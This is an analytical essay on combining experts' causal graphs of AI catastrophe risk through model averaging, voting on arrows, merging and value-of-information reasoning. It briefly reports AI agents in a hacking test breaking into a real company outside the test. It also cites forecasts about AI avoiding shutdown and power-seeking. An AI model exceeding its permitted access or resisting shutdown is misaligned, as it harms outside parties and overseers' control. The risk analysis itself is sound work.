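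Part of the gap was about timing. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. An analyst who divides her weights between two undated graphs would miss this disagreement about timing.

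### Finding questions that separate the graphs

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried a more systematic way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that would greatly change that estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, either on its own or given an earlier event the person had named. The answers form a tree, which is a simple Bayesian network.

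The researchers turned the events into 75 questions with definite answers. Eight forecasters estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their risk estimates if it did or didn't happen. A question's score was the amount a forecaster expected to learn from the answer, as a share of what she would learn from being told whether AI causes extinction.

The question of whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response scored highest, at 6.34%. The question of whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms from many people by 2030, for instance by stopping 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, came second at 3.55%. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites, the best of which scored 0.28%. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the researchers'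 were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). Those with later deadlines did even better on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The method takes a lot of work, and eight people is a small panel. A more basic limitation for setting structural weights is that a question can change a person's estimate of the risk without helping her choose between graphs. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, for example, both groups gave a 5% chance that by 2030 somebody would find a solution to the alignment problem that most people who had studied it agreed should work. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's median estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, but because both groups thought it equally likely, whether it happened wouldn't give an outsider a reason to change her weights. A question helps her choose only if the graphs give different probabilities for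 the event it asks about, which can itself be harmless.

### What has happened since 2023

Most of the questions in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* have a 2030 deadline and can resolve before then only if the answer is yes. Since August 2024, *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the forecasting site Metaculus, has collected forecasts on the extinction question and four of the most informative earlier questions.

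People may still argue about the answers in 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked how difficult "avoiding shutdown" had to be. It could mean that an AI system starts new copies of itself when someone turns one off, or that it breaks into secure computing centres and runs from there. The second would be much harder, so METR could reasonably answer yes under one reading and no under the other.

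Forecasters already have a track record on some nearer events. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, a September 2025 follow-up to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that then occurred. This is a reason to trust their dates less, but a much weaker reason to change the weights on the graphs, because both sides of the 2023 study already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (88% for the concerned and 90% for the skeptics). They disagreed about what would happen afterwards, which benchmark results don't test. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how far an accurate forecast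 for 2030 should make us trust the same person's forecast for 2100.

Real incidents are closer to the matter in dispute. In the summer of 2026, AI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into the systems of a real company outside the test. The company reported the attack, and the developer traced it to its agents and moved to contain them. The likelihood of this evidence is the probability of such a break-in times the probability that people would catch it. These figures are invented:

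| Structure | Break-in | Caught, given a break-in | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-step chain | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Ruin by default | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| Slow diffusion | 20% | 90% | 18% |

If the three structures start with equal weights, the incident lowers slow diffusion to 14% and raises the other two to 43% each. The break-in and the containment favour opposite structures, so the incident doesn't separate the chain from ruin by default. For the incident to favour ruin by default over the chain by two to one, the chain's likelihood would have to be 27%.

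People who hold these views could dispute the figures. Narayanan and Kapoor might say that software has always had security failures and that they expected this one too. If their 20% becomes 60%, all three likelihoods are 54% and the weights don't change. Soares might say that he was writing about far more capable systems, and that of course people can catch weaker ones. Changing his 60% to 90%, with the rest of the table unchanged, puts ruin by default at 53%. Slow accumulation has no variable for a break-in, so nobody can calculate a likelihood for it until somebody adds that variable.

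These adjustments are easy to make now that everyone knows what happened, but forecasts written down in advance are harder to adjust. In 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to forecast whether by 2030 a developer would try to disable an AI system that cost at least $10 million to develop after it showed "power-seeking behavior", defined to include autonomous hacking. The median forecast was 30% in the concerned group and 5% among the skeptics, so if a developer did try, an outsider who started with equal weights would put 86% on the concerned group's graph. Whether the 2026 incident counts is debatable, since stopping a group of agents is different from disabling the model they run on. If a developer did try to disable such a system, the two groups themselves would be further apart than when the study began, with median estimates of the risk at 30% and 0.2%.

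### Variants of the same graph

Weighting every graph equally favors ideas that appear on the list in more versions. Suppose the list has three versions of Carlsmith's chain, with risks of 4%, 5% and 6%, and one rival graph with a risk of 60%. Weighting all four equally gives the chain 75% of the weight and an average risk of 18.75%. If the analyst instead gives half the weight to the rival graph and splits the other half equally among the three versions of the chain, the average rises to 32.5%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

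This double counting is hard to avoid because people tend to publish variants of well-known models. All eleven models that the health economist replicated used Carlsmith's six steps. Adding Soares's argument as a twelfth model, with equal weight on each, would give the six-step chain 92% of the total weight.

Grouping models into families helps, but someone has to decide whether each model is a variant or a rival. The race model is a borderline case because its classification depends on the dispute. It belongs with the chain, since it keeps the chain's steps, if the dispute is about whether a single failure is enough for catastrophe, but it is a rival if the dispute is about whether delay makes humanity safer.

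Climate scientists have had a similar argument. Research groups run their own climate models, and a common practice was to average the results with one vote per model. Critics, including Reto Knutti, questioned this "model democracy". Many of the models share code or descend from the same earlier model, so several votes may represent largely the same work. One remedy gives more weight to models that reproduce the past climate well and less to models that closely resemble others. In its simplest form, three nearly identical models share one vote.

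One objection to this remedy is that climate models may resemble each other because they all get the physics right, in which case giving them less weight throws away good evidence. Climate scientists can partly check this against more than a century of temperature records. AI catastrophe has no comparable record, so an analyst can adjust the weights for resemblance but not for accuracy. The adjustment keeps the chain from gaining weight through repetition, but it doesn't show whether the chain deserves more weight than its rival.

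### When no graph on the list is right

Posterior weights add up to 1 over the graphs on the list, which leaves nothing for a graph that nobody has drawn. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg dealt with the simplest version of this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about very small risks such as the chance that a particle collider destroys the Earth. They pointed out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is sound, so the full probability is

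P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. As an invented case, suppose the risk is 1% if a model is sound and 10% if it isn't, and analysts are 80% confident in the model. The total is 0.8% + 2% = 2.8%.

More than two-thirds of that total comes from the chance that the model is wrong. Refining the model until it gives 0.1% would lower the total only to 2.1%, but checking the model until the analysts were 95% confident it was right would lower the total to 1.45%.

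The 10% is the weak point, because the analysts have to estimate it without the model. It can also be lower than the model's own figure. If a model puts the risk at 60%, and the analysts again have 80% confidence in the model and put the risk at 10% if it is wrong, their overall estimate is 50%. Doubt about a model raises a very low estimate and lowers a very high one, so it doesn't inherently support either optimists or pessimists.

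An analyst who has listed several graphs can add a catch-all hypothesis, "none of these", and give it some weight. One reason to do so is that the median answer for "other" was 20% in the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers.

A catch-all has no probability tables, so nobody can calculate its likelihood. In the earlier example, a year in which several safeguards failed without serious harm had a likelihood of 0.8 under graph 1 and 0.3 under graph 2. Suppose the two graphs start at 40% each and the catch-all at 20%. If we guess a likelihood of 0.1 for the catch-all, its weight falls to 4%. If we guess 0.9, its weight rises to 29%.

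A catch-all doesn't predict the results of an intervention either. If it has a weight of 20% and the risk under it could be anything from 0% to 100%, the average risk after the developer releases its system is between 14% and 34%. Reporting that range is more honest than choosing a number for the catch-all. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends measures called Belief and Plausibility for situations like this, where ignorance matters more than chance. If one side of a die definitely has a star and three others might, the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6 and the Plausibility is 4/6.

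A range may be enough to make a decision. With the losses in the earlier example, holding back is the developer's better choice at any risk above 10%, which covers the whole range from 14% to 34%. If the catch-all's weight were 50%, the range would run from 9% to 59%. Because this range includes risks below 10%, the developer would need another way to decide.

If every graph on a list is wrong, more data can make the list more misleading. Suppose a safeguard fails in half of all tests, but the predicted failure rate is 20% under graph 1 and 70% under graph 2. After 100 tests with 50 failures, the evidence favours graph 2 by about 800,000 to one. Bayesian model averaging then predicts a rate of 70%, although a mixture of the two graphs would predict the rate better.

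Stacking, an alternative used in statistics, looks for that mixture. The analyst sets some of the data aside, fits the graphs to the rest, and chooses the weights that give the best combined prediction of the data she set aside. In this example, stacking would give about 40% to graph 1 and 60% to graph 2, for a predicted rate of 50%. It also largely avoids double counting, because a second copy of graph 2 can't improve the mixture and would only split the 60% with the first.

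Both graphs are wrong, so the 40% and 60% weights aren't the probabilities that each is correct. Stacking also needs many cases of the outcome it predicts. Developers may run hundreds of safety tests, but a mixture that predicts test results well could still be badly wrong about catastrophe. If two graphs are observationally equivalent and fit the tests equally well, every mixture of them gets the same score, so stacking can't choose between them.

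## Merging several experts' graphs into one

If the experts could agree on one graph, nobody would need to weight several. Model averaging combines the graphs' predictions but keeps the graphs separate. Merging combines the graphs into one, so everyone can inspect the same arrows and use them to compare policies. An obvious way to merge the graphs is to have the experts vote on each arrow.

### Voting on arrows

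Suppose three experts draw graphs of racing, safety effort and serious accidents. Racing may reduce safety effort, low safety effort may cause accidents, and an accident may frighten developers or governments into slowing the race. Each expert accepts two of these arrows and rejects one.

| Expert | Graph | What a treaty that ends the race would change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | racing → safety effort → accidents | safety effort and accidents |
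| 2 | safety effort → accidents → racing | neither |
| 3 | accidents → racing → safety effort | safety effort only |

Each arrow appears in two of the three experts' graphs, so the majority graph includes them all and forms a loop that no expert drew: racing → safety effort → accidents → racing. The usual method of calculating probabilities doesn't work on this graph, because it starts with a variable that doesn't depend on any other, and every variable in the loop depends on another.

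*Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) gives an example with the same pattern, in which an aid agency asks three experts how crop yields, famine and political conflict affect one another. Accepting every arrow that any expert draws produces the same loop. Requiring unanimity prevents loops, but in the AI example it leaves no arrows at all, which would mean that racing, safety effort and accidents have no effect on one another.

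Software that combines graphs by voting has the same problem and usually removes the loops afterwards. *CauTion* (2026) asks a language model about the arrows with the closest votes in a loop, and if that fails, it removes the arrows with the least support. *iTAG* (2026), a project that labels texts with causal graphs, also removes the least-supported arrow and breaks ties by the order in which the variables are listed. This tie-breaking rule is harmless when the aim is to score labels consistently. In the AI example, however, all three arrows are tied, so the order of the list would determine whether the treaty appears to reduce accidents.

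### Why no voting rule is fully satisfactory

Other rules share this problem with majority voting. Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, no rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must accept any combination of loop-free graphs (universal domain) and always produce a loop-free graph (acyclicity). Whether the consensus includes an arrow must depend only on the experts' judgements about that arrow, and the rule must not favour either including it or leaving it out (unbiasedness). No expert's graph may become the consensus regardless of what the others think (non-dictatorship). The result is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining voters' rankings of candidates.

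Universal domain is often the easiest condition to give up. If the experts agree on the order of events and draw arrows only from earlier to later ones, no voting threshold can create a loop. In the example, all three arrows fit in one graph if the modeler uses separate variables for each year. Dating the variables doesn't help if one expert thinks racing came first and reduced safety effort, while another thinks low safety effort came first and led to racing.

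Majority voting is also safe if we can line up the experts so that, for each arrow, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of experts, the majority graph is then the graph of the person in the middle. Field's two clusters, in which experts see AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, suggest such a line. But someone who fears a slow decline of institutions without any AI takeover has no obvious place on it.

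Another option is to require a large majority. Each expert's loop-free graph must leave out at least one arrow of any loop, so the average support for the arrows in a loop of m variables can't exceed (m − 1)/m. If every arrow needs more support than that, no loop survives. *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation* (2026) derives the same limit for graphs with unequal weights. In a six-variable graph, an arrow would need more than five-sixths of the votes, or at least 19 of the 22 participants in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Any arrow that divided the 11 concerned experts from the 11 skeptics would be left out. A missing arrow means there is no direct effect, so the consensus graph would contradict half the group. Bradley and colleagues leave this trade-off as an unsolved problem.

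The group could instead vote on one arrow at a time and skip any arrow that would complete a loop. In the AI example, the first two arrows voted on would pass and the third would be skipped, so whoever set the voting order would choose which expert's graph won. The group could also look for the loop-free graph with the fewest total differences from the experts' graphs, but the result is a three-way tie. Each expert's own graph differs from the other two by four arrows in total, and every other loop-free graph has a higher total.

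Voting can even remove an effect that everyone accepts. Suppose three experts agree that racing leads to catastrophe, but one thinks it does so by reducing safety effort, another by weakening security, and the third by rushing systems into use. Each arrow from racing gets only one vote, so racing has no effect on anything in the majority graph. Bradley and colleagues raise a case like this but offer no solution.

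### How averaging breaks an agreed independence

A group could avoid voting by averaging the experts' probabilities and inferring the structure from the result. This can fail even when the experts agree on the structure. Suppose two experts both consider A and B independent, but one gives each a probability of 0.9 and the other gives each 0.1. As in the earlier two-step example, their probabilities that both A and B happen average 0.41, but multiplying the average probability of each, 0.5, gives only 0.25. A and B are therefore dependent in the averaged probabilities, although both experts consider them independent.

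For two equally weighted experts, the gap is (a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4, where a₁ and a₂ are their probabilities for A and b₁ and b₂ are their probabilities for B. Here it is 0.8 × 0.8/4 = 0.16. The gap is zero only if the experts agree about A or about B.

Statisticians have known since at least 1903, when Udny Yule pointed it out, that averaging probabilities can break an independence that every expert accepts. Robert Laddaga used this in 1977 to argue against averaging, and Lehrer and Wagner replied to him in *Probability amalgamation and the independence issue* (1983). But Bradley and colleagues cite proofs from 1980 and 1981 that averaging is the only method with two attractive properties: the group's probability for an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and the group gives zero probability to any event that every expert gives zero probability. Christian Genest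 and Carl Wagner later showed that many other methods also break agreed independences, and concluded that nobody should insist on preserving them. Bradley and colleagues disagree when the independence rests on a shared view about causes.

The new dependence reflects our uncertainty about which expert is right. If one expert is right about both A and B, learning that A has happened is evidence for the first expert, so the probability of B should rise from 0.5 to 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. But *making* A happen is not evidence for either expert, so the probability of B given do(A) stays at 0.5. A modeler who saw only the averaged probabilities might draw an arrow from A to B and then wrongly expect a policy that prevents A to reduce the probability of B. She also couldn't distinguish this dependence from the real one that Grossi describes, in which one layer of protection fails because another has failed.

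In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) consider other ways of combining probabilities when all the experts share a graph. One is geometric averaging, which multiplies the experts' probabilities for each complete outcome, takes the root and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, it gives 0.25 and keeps A and B independent, but it can fail to preserve independence when A and B both cause a third variable, as in an AND gate.

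Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards fail independently, each with probability 50%, and that a catastrophe requires both to fail. If both fail, one expert puts the probability of catastrophe at 90% and the other at 10%. Geometric averaging lowers the probability of each failure to 44% and the probability of both from 25% to 17%, and the failures are no longer independent, even though the experts disagreed only about what would follow them. Pennock and Wellman prove that if a method always keeps agreed independences between events, and sets the odds between two outcomes using only the experts' probabilities for those two, it must either copy one expert or sometimes change probabilities that all the experts share.

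### Chains filled in with group averages

The gap can grow with the length of a chain. Suppose one expert gives each of six steps an 80% chance, given the earlier steps, and another gives each step 40%. Their estimates of the risk are then 26.2% and 0.4%, which average 13.3%. A modeler who averages each step first gets 60% for every step and a risk of only 4.7%. Filling in a chain like Carlsmith's with group averages can therefore give a much lower estimate than averaging the same people's estimates of the risk. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the source of the 1.6% estimate, the health economist Bates used random draws that affect the ordinary average in the same way.

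Averaging the experts' answers for each step can also overstate their estimates of the overall risk. If one expert gives two steps 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both put the overall risk at 0.09, but multiplying the averaged steps gives 0.25. A survey that publishes only the average for each step doesn't show whether multiplying those averages gives too high or too low a figure, so the modeler needs each respondent's full set of answers.

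Averaging the steps first is sometimes better. Dietrich and List (2013) argue for combining judgements about basic events before deriving the rest from them. This suits a group whose members know about different steps, such as an engineer who can judge whether a system is feasible and a political scientist who can judge whether governments would ban it. It works less well if one underlying belief, such as how quickly AI will improve, shapes each person's answers to every step. In that case, 13.3% is the better summary of the two experts' views.

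### Settling structure before numbers

Bradley and colleagues propose that the group first agree on a graph, using one of the ways around their theorem, and then average the experts' numbers separately for each probability table. The combined model then keeps every independence that the agreed graph implies. The experts also supply fewer numbers (nine instead of fifteen in a famine graph with four yes-or-no variables), and the group can give more weight in each table to the people who know most about it.

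Pennock and Wellman show that averaging tables separately makes the answer depend on the direction of the arrows. In their example, the experts' beliefs stay the same, but the probability of two events happening together is 30% if the arrow runs from the first to the second and 33% if it runs the other way. This would be a serious fault if the direction were only a convenience for the calculation, but in a causal graph it has a meaning, so it may reasonably affect the answer. The group then needs a better reason than a narrow vote for choosing the direction.

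It is harder to know what an expert who voted against an arrow should put in its table. Suppose the group adopts the chain from the first section, racing → safety effort → catastrophe, but one expert believes the fork, in which safety effort causes racing. She must still give the probability of low safety effort with and without a race.

If she answers as an observer, she says 80% and 20%, the same as an expert who believes the chain. The merged graph then doesn't reflect her objection, and the risk after a treaty is 8%. If she answers as though somebody had started or stopped the race from outside, she says 50% both times. Averaging her answers with those of one believer in the chain gives 65% and 35%, and the risk after a treaty is 10.25%, the same as under model averaging. But the merged graph then predicts low safety effort in only 65% of observed races, although both experts expect 80%.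 Bradley and colleagues mention a third possibility, asking her to suppose that the consensus graph is correct, but they leave open how she would get an answer from a graph she doesn't believe.

### When two graphs are compatible

Merging works well when one expert's graph only adds detail to another's. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) defines this precisely for models that use equations instead of probability tables, so that a variable's causes fix its value. Two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model agrees with the other about that variable's causes and is at least as detailed.

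Suppose one expert draws racing → catastrophe and another draws racing → safety effort → catastrophe. The second account can replace the first if it passes three tests:

- Racing, the only cause in the first graph, is also the nearest shared variable that leads to catastrophe in the second.
- In the second graph, outside factors affect catastrophe only through racing.
- Both models give the same result for catastrophe at every setting of racing.

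The second test is strict, since safety effort surely has causes other than racing. A weaker version of the definition lets the modeler assume that any outside factor one expert left out stays at a default value. The merged model then takes each variable's equation from whichever expert describes that variable more fully.

Alrajeh and colleagues prove that merging compatible models never creates a loop and preserves each expert's conclusions about the variables in that expert's model, given those default values. The merged model can also answer new questions, such as what happens if a policy changes one variable from each model. They say the method satisfies all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except neutrality between including an arrow and leaving it out. But it also fails the condition that a method accept every combination of graphs, because it merges only compatible models. It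 also assumes that experts who use the same name for a variable mean the same thing by it, which is often untrue of "capability" or "catastrophe".

Many disputes about AI would fail the test. If one expert thinks racing does harm only by reducing safety effort and another adds a direct arrow from racing to catastrophe, neither account contains the other. Alrajeh and colleagues find the same problem in the famine example, where the experts disagree about whether political conflict causes famine directly or only by reducing crop yields.

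Sometimes two models conflict only in part. Alrajeh and colleagues compare two accounts of radicalization in American prisons that differ on what keeps order inside the prisons but are compatible on what separates prisoners from radical communities outside. A policymaker can merge the compatible parts and look for interventions there. Similarly, a modeler could merge Soares's list into the alignment layer used by Cappelen and colleagues, if both sides agreed on what counts as failure.

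An arrow may also be missing only because the expert never considered it. In *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2020) have each expert list the possible causes she considered, including the ones she rejected. If one expert considered everything another did, and her model can reproduce the other's findings, the merged model uses her account. The direct arrow from racing to catastrophe could therefore enter the merged graph if the first expert had never thought about it, but not if she had looked for the effect and found none. Her graph looks the same in both cases, so the modeler has to ask her whether she considered the arrow.

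### What to do with incompatible graphs

When experts contradict each other, Alrajeh and colleagues use probabilities again. The policymaker states her confidence in each expert, treats their chances of being right as independent, and rules out any combination in which contradictory experts are both right. Their worked example can be adapted to AI. Expert 1, in whom the policymaker has confidence 0.4, thinks racing affects the outcome only through safety effort. Expert 2 (0.6) adds a direct arrow from racing to the outcome. Expert 3 (0.5) agrees with expert 2 but adds a cause of racing. Only experts 2 and 3 are compatible.

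| Who is right | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 14% |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 32% |
| Only expert 3 | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 21% |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 32% |

The direct arrow gets a probability of 86%. Without expert 3 it would get 69%, so the policymaker should first find out whether expert 3 reached this view independently or took it from expert 2. The independence assumption also gives a probability of 21% to an impossible case in the table, the one in which only expert 3 is right. Expert 3's graph contains everything in expert 2's, so if expert 3 is right, expert 2 must be too.

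Merging can remove disagreements that come from differences in detail or focus. If the experts still disagree about an arrow, the policymaker is left with a weighted list of graphs and has to decide whether to average them or keep them separate.

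## What an average over graphs hides

In an invented example, two graphs show different effects of a pause in AI development. Under both, the risk of catastrophe is 20% without a pause. In graph A, a less careful rival takes the lead during the pause and the risk rises to 30%. In graph B, safety research gains time and the risk falls to 10%. A policymaker who gives the graphs equal weight gets an average risk of 20% with or without a pause. The pause looks irrelevant, although it changes the risk by ten percentage points under either graph.

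This is a sign disagreement, in which a policy lowers risk under one graph and raises it under another. If the policymaker could find out which graph is right before choosing, she would reject the pause under A, for a risk of 20%, and adopt it under B, for a risk of 10%. She thinks the two graphs are equally likely, so her expected risk would be 15%. This five-point improvement is the value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if a question is answered before the decision. An imperfect answer is worth less, and with a study that picks the right graph 80% of the time, her expected risk would be 17%.

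Other pairs of graphs produce the same averages:

| What the graphs imply | First graph: no pause, pause | Second graph: no pause, pause | Average: no pause, pause | Value of learning which is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite effects, same risk without a pause | 20%, 30% | 20%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 5 points |
| No effect | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 20%, 20% | 0 |
| No effect, different risks without a pause | 10%, 10% | 30%, 30% | 20%, 20% | 0 |
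| Opposite effects, different risks without a pause | 10%, 30% | 30%, 10% | 20%, 20% | 10 points |

If a pause changes nothing under either graph, the averages are the same as in the original example, but learning which graph is right is worth nothing. Also reporting the variance doesn't reliably help. In the last two rows, every average is 20% and every standard deviation across the graphs is 10 points, yet learning which graph is right is worth nothing in one case and 10 points in the other. A reader can tell these two cases apart only by seeing the effect of the pause under each graph.

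The problem remains when the weights are unequal. If graph A in the original example has weight p, the value of information is 10 points times p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Investigating would therefore help the policymaker most when the weights are equal, which is also when her two options have the same average and look equally good.

### The argument, one premise at a time

The case against averaging can be written as four premises:

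1. Experts' graphs sometimes imply opposite effects for the same policy.
2. Averaging cancels opposite effects.
3. Nothing is more useful to learn before deciding than which of those effects is real.
4. The people who decide see only the average.

If all four are true, averaging hides the disagreement that matters most.

The literature on AI risk contains examples of opposite effects. In Bates's race model, each year of delay lowered the risk by about a tenth of a percentage point, because researchers had more time to solve alignment. Grossi argued that a failed attempt to ban research could raise the risk. People similarly disagree about restricting access to the most advanced models, depending on whether they mainly fear misuse or concentrated power.

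These disputes are less clear-cut than the invented one. Bates and Grossi could both be right, because Bates assumes the delay succeeds and Grossi's ban fails. In the earlier illustration of Grossi's point, the risk was 25% if nobody tried a ban, 60% after a failed attempt and zero after a successful one. With those figures, an attempt lowers the risk if its chance of success is above about 58%. Two analysts who put that chance at 70% and 50% would disagree about the sign of the effect while using the same graph. Sign disagreements can therefore come from parameters as well as structure, and averaging over parameters can hide them too. Nobody knows how common such disagreements are. Surveys of the probability of catastrophe don't settle this, because an expert can answer 20% without saying whether a pause would raise or lower that figure.

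Averaging cancels opposite effects completely only if the weighted effects are equal in size, as they are here at 50–50. If graph A has a weight of 60%, the average risk is 22% with a pause and 20% without. The policymaker can see that her weights favor not pausing, but the two-point gap makes the question look minor. Learning which graph is right would still lower the expected risk by four percentage points.

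Whether these effects are the most useful to learn about depends on what else is in dispute. Experts whose estimates of catastrophe run from 0% to 70% may all agree about what a pause would do, in which case the spread has no bearing on whether to pause. A disagreement can also matter a great deal when the graphs agree on an effect's sign. If a pause lowers the risk by one point under one graph and 15 under another, and does as much harm to society as five points of risk would, it is worthwhile only under the second graph. Knowing which graph is right is then worth two points of risk at equal weights.

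A formula from Kaptein covers both kinds of case. For a yes-or-no policy, the loss from acting is the policy's cost minus the benefit of its effect, adjusted for any cost or benefit that arises only under a particular graph. Information has value if this loss is positive under some graphs and negative under others. The third premise should therefore be about graphs under which different options are best, whatever the sign of the effect on risk.

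The premise also assumes that somebody can find out which graph is correct. If A and B were observationally equivalent, passive data could never tell them apart, and the five points would measure only what the policymaker loses by not knowing. In this example, though, graph A depends on whether a rival is close behind, whether that rival would join the pause and how careful it is, and each of these leaves some evidence she can look for before deciding.

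The last premise is that decision-makers see only the average. It is about what analysts publish, so it can be false even when the first three are true.

### Keith and Morgan on pooling experts

Specialists in environmental policy made this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (1996), Keith objected to pooling the views of experts who hold different models of the climate. His frequent co-author M. Granger Morgan made the same objection in a 2014 paper on expert elicitation, the practice of asking experts for carefully reasoned judgments, often as probabilities. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk partly based on that paper, Morgan says it is generally better to display the range of judgments than to combine them. He warns that if the experts rely on very different models of the science, the combined distribution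 may not represent anyone's view.

The pause example fits Morgan's description. Someone who accepts graph A expects a risk of 30% after a pause, and someone who accepts graph B expects 10%, so neither expects 20%. But a policymaker who is unsure between them can hold 20% as her own view without confusion, just as she can give a 50% chance to a coin that has already landed. Morgan warns against treating that figure as what the experts believe.

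Equal weights are hard to defend for a panel like Morgan's. He selects experts to cover all the major schools of thought, without trying to match how many people belong to each, so equal weights would mostly reflect whom he invited. Equal weights would have the same problem in the study that recruited 11 concerned experts and 11 skeptics. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* notes that the share of experts who give an estimate may not be proportional to the probability that it is correct.

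His firmest rule is never to combine experts' distributions if the result will go into a non-linear model, one whose output doesn't rise in a straight line with its inputs. This is too strict. If only one input is uncertain and the analyst takes a weighted mixture of the experts' full distributions, running the mixture through any model gives the same average output as running each expert's distribution separately and averaging the results. The rule is right if she averages the experts' best guesses first. If one expert thinks safety researchers need one more year and another thinks they need nine, a model that uses the average of five years will give a six-year pause a 100% chance of being long enough, although at equal weights the chance is only 50%. The rule is also right when each expert's estimates of several inputs are linked, because pooling the inputs one at a time loses the link,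 as it did in the example with two steps at 10% or 90%.

Morgan does recommend some work that puts weights on models. In a study of whether low doses of formaldehyde cause cancer, John Evans and colleagues used probability trees in which each expert judged the relative likelihood of rival accounts of how the body takes up and responds to the chemical. An expert who fills in such a tree is doing something close to Bayesian model averaging in her head. But the weights are her own, and the tree preserves what each account implies, so an analyst can go back to it and see where two experts disagree.

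### What a careful averager loses

Nearly all of the argument so far is compatible with averaging over graphs. A single decision-maker with sound weights makes the best choice available to her if she averages the losses of each option rather than the recommended actions. In the pause example, she is right to be indifferent. If the pause also does harm equivalent to two percentage points of risk, her average is 22% with the pause and 20% without, so she should reject it. Knowing that the graphs give different results doesn't change this, because she can't yet tell which graph is right.

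Nor does averaging prevent her from seeing what an investigation would be worth. She calculates it in three steps:

1. Average each option over the graphs and note the lowest loss, here 20%.
2. Find the best option under each graph separately, then average those best results. Without the extra cost this gives 15%, and with it 16%.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The value of information is five points without the cost and four with it.

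The second step uses the separate results from each graph, which she already needed to calculate the average. The fault is in reporting only the 20%. A policymaker given that figure alone can still choose between the two options, but can't tell whether to commission a study first.

This reply is correct for one person with defensible weights. It also applies to people who think they can avoid weights by refusing to average. If a pause is free, a policymaker who rejects it is acting as though graph A had a weight of at least 50%, even if she never states a number. The only exception is if she uses a decision rule that doesn't compare expected losses.

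### Several parties, poor weights and irreversible choices

Governments, companies and the public rarely give the graphs the same weights. If one party gives graph A a weight of 80% and another gives it 20%, the first will estimate the risk from a pause at 26% and the second at 14%. Averaging their weights gives each graph 50% and puts the risk at 20% with or without a pause. The group then appears indifferent, although neither party is. Morgan's warning applies fully here, because no single decision-maker holds the 20% estimate.

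The pooled figures also overstate how much a study would help. With perfect information, the first party expects a risk of 18% and the second 12%, each two points lower than if it got its own way without the study. Both would therefore gain by agreeing in advance to follow the study's result, but the gain under the pooled weights is five points. With the study that is right 80% of the time, the pooled gain is three points, but neither party expects to gain anything. A result against the first party would lower its weight on graph A from 80% to 50%, just enough to make it indifferent. An analyst who uses the pooled weights might therefore recommend an expensive study that neither side would act on.

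The parties may also value outcomes differently. A developer loses revenue during a pause, while people who will never use its products bear part of the risk. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* advises that when values diverge widely, reporting the different views may be more appropriate than combining them. Averaging losses requires measuring everyone's gains and losses on one scale, and choosing that scale is a political decision.

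Poorly supported weights cause trouble even for a single decision-maker. Suppose she can defend any weight on graph A between 30% and 70%. The average risk is then between 16% and 24% with a pause and 20% without one, so she can't tell whether a pause would raise or lower the risk. The harm from a mistake depends on how far her weight is from the one the evidence supports. If the evidence supports 60% on graph A and she uses 45%, she adopts a pause that adds two percentage points to the risk. If it supports 90%, the same choice adds eight.

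Morgan gives a reason to expect poor weights here. He says predictive expertise becomes more doubtful as questions move away from natural science toward individual and social behavior. Graph A is mostly a claim about what a rival company or state will do if others stop. An engineer who knows a great deal about AI systems may have no special ability to predict that.

However, the decision-maker does not always need a precise weight. If the pause has no downside, she needs to know only whether graph B is more likely than graph A. If it has a downside of two points, graph B's weight has to reach 60% before the pause is worthwhile. Judging whether the weight is above this break-even point is often easier than estimating the weight precisely, but she can calculate the break-even point only if she has each graph's results.

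The reply is also limited when a choice is irreversible, because the information may arrive after the decision. For example, developers might choose between going ahead now, which nobody can undo, and pausing for a year before reviewing the evidence. If graph A turns out to be right, they resume having lost a little ground, and the risk is 22%. If graph B turns out to be right, they continue the pause, and the risk is 10%. The expected risk of pausing and then reviewing is 16%, compared with 20% for either going ahead now or committing to a full pause.

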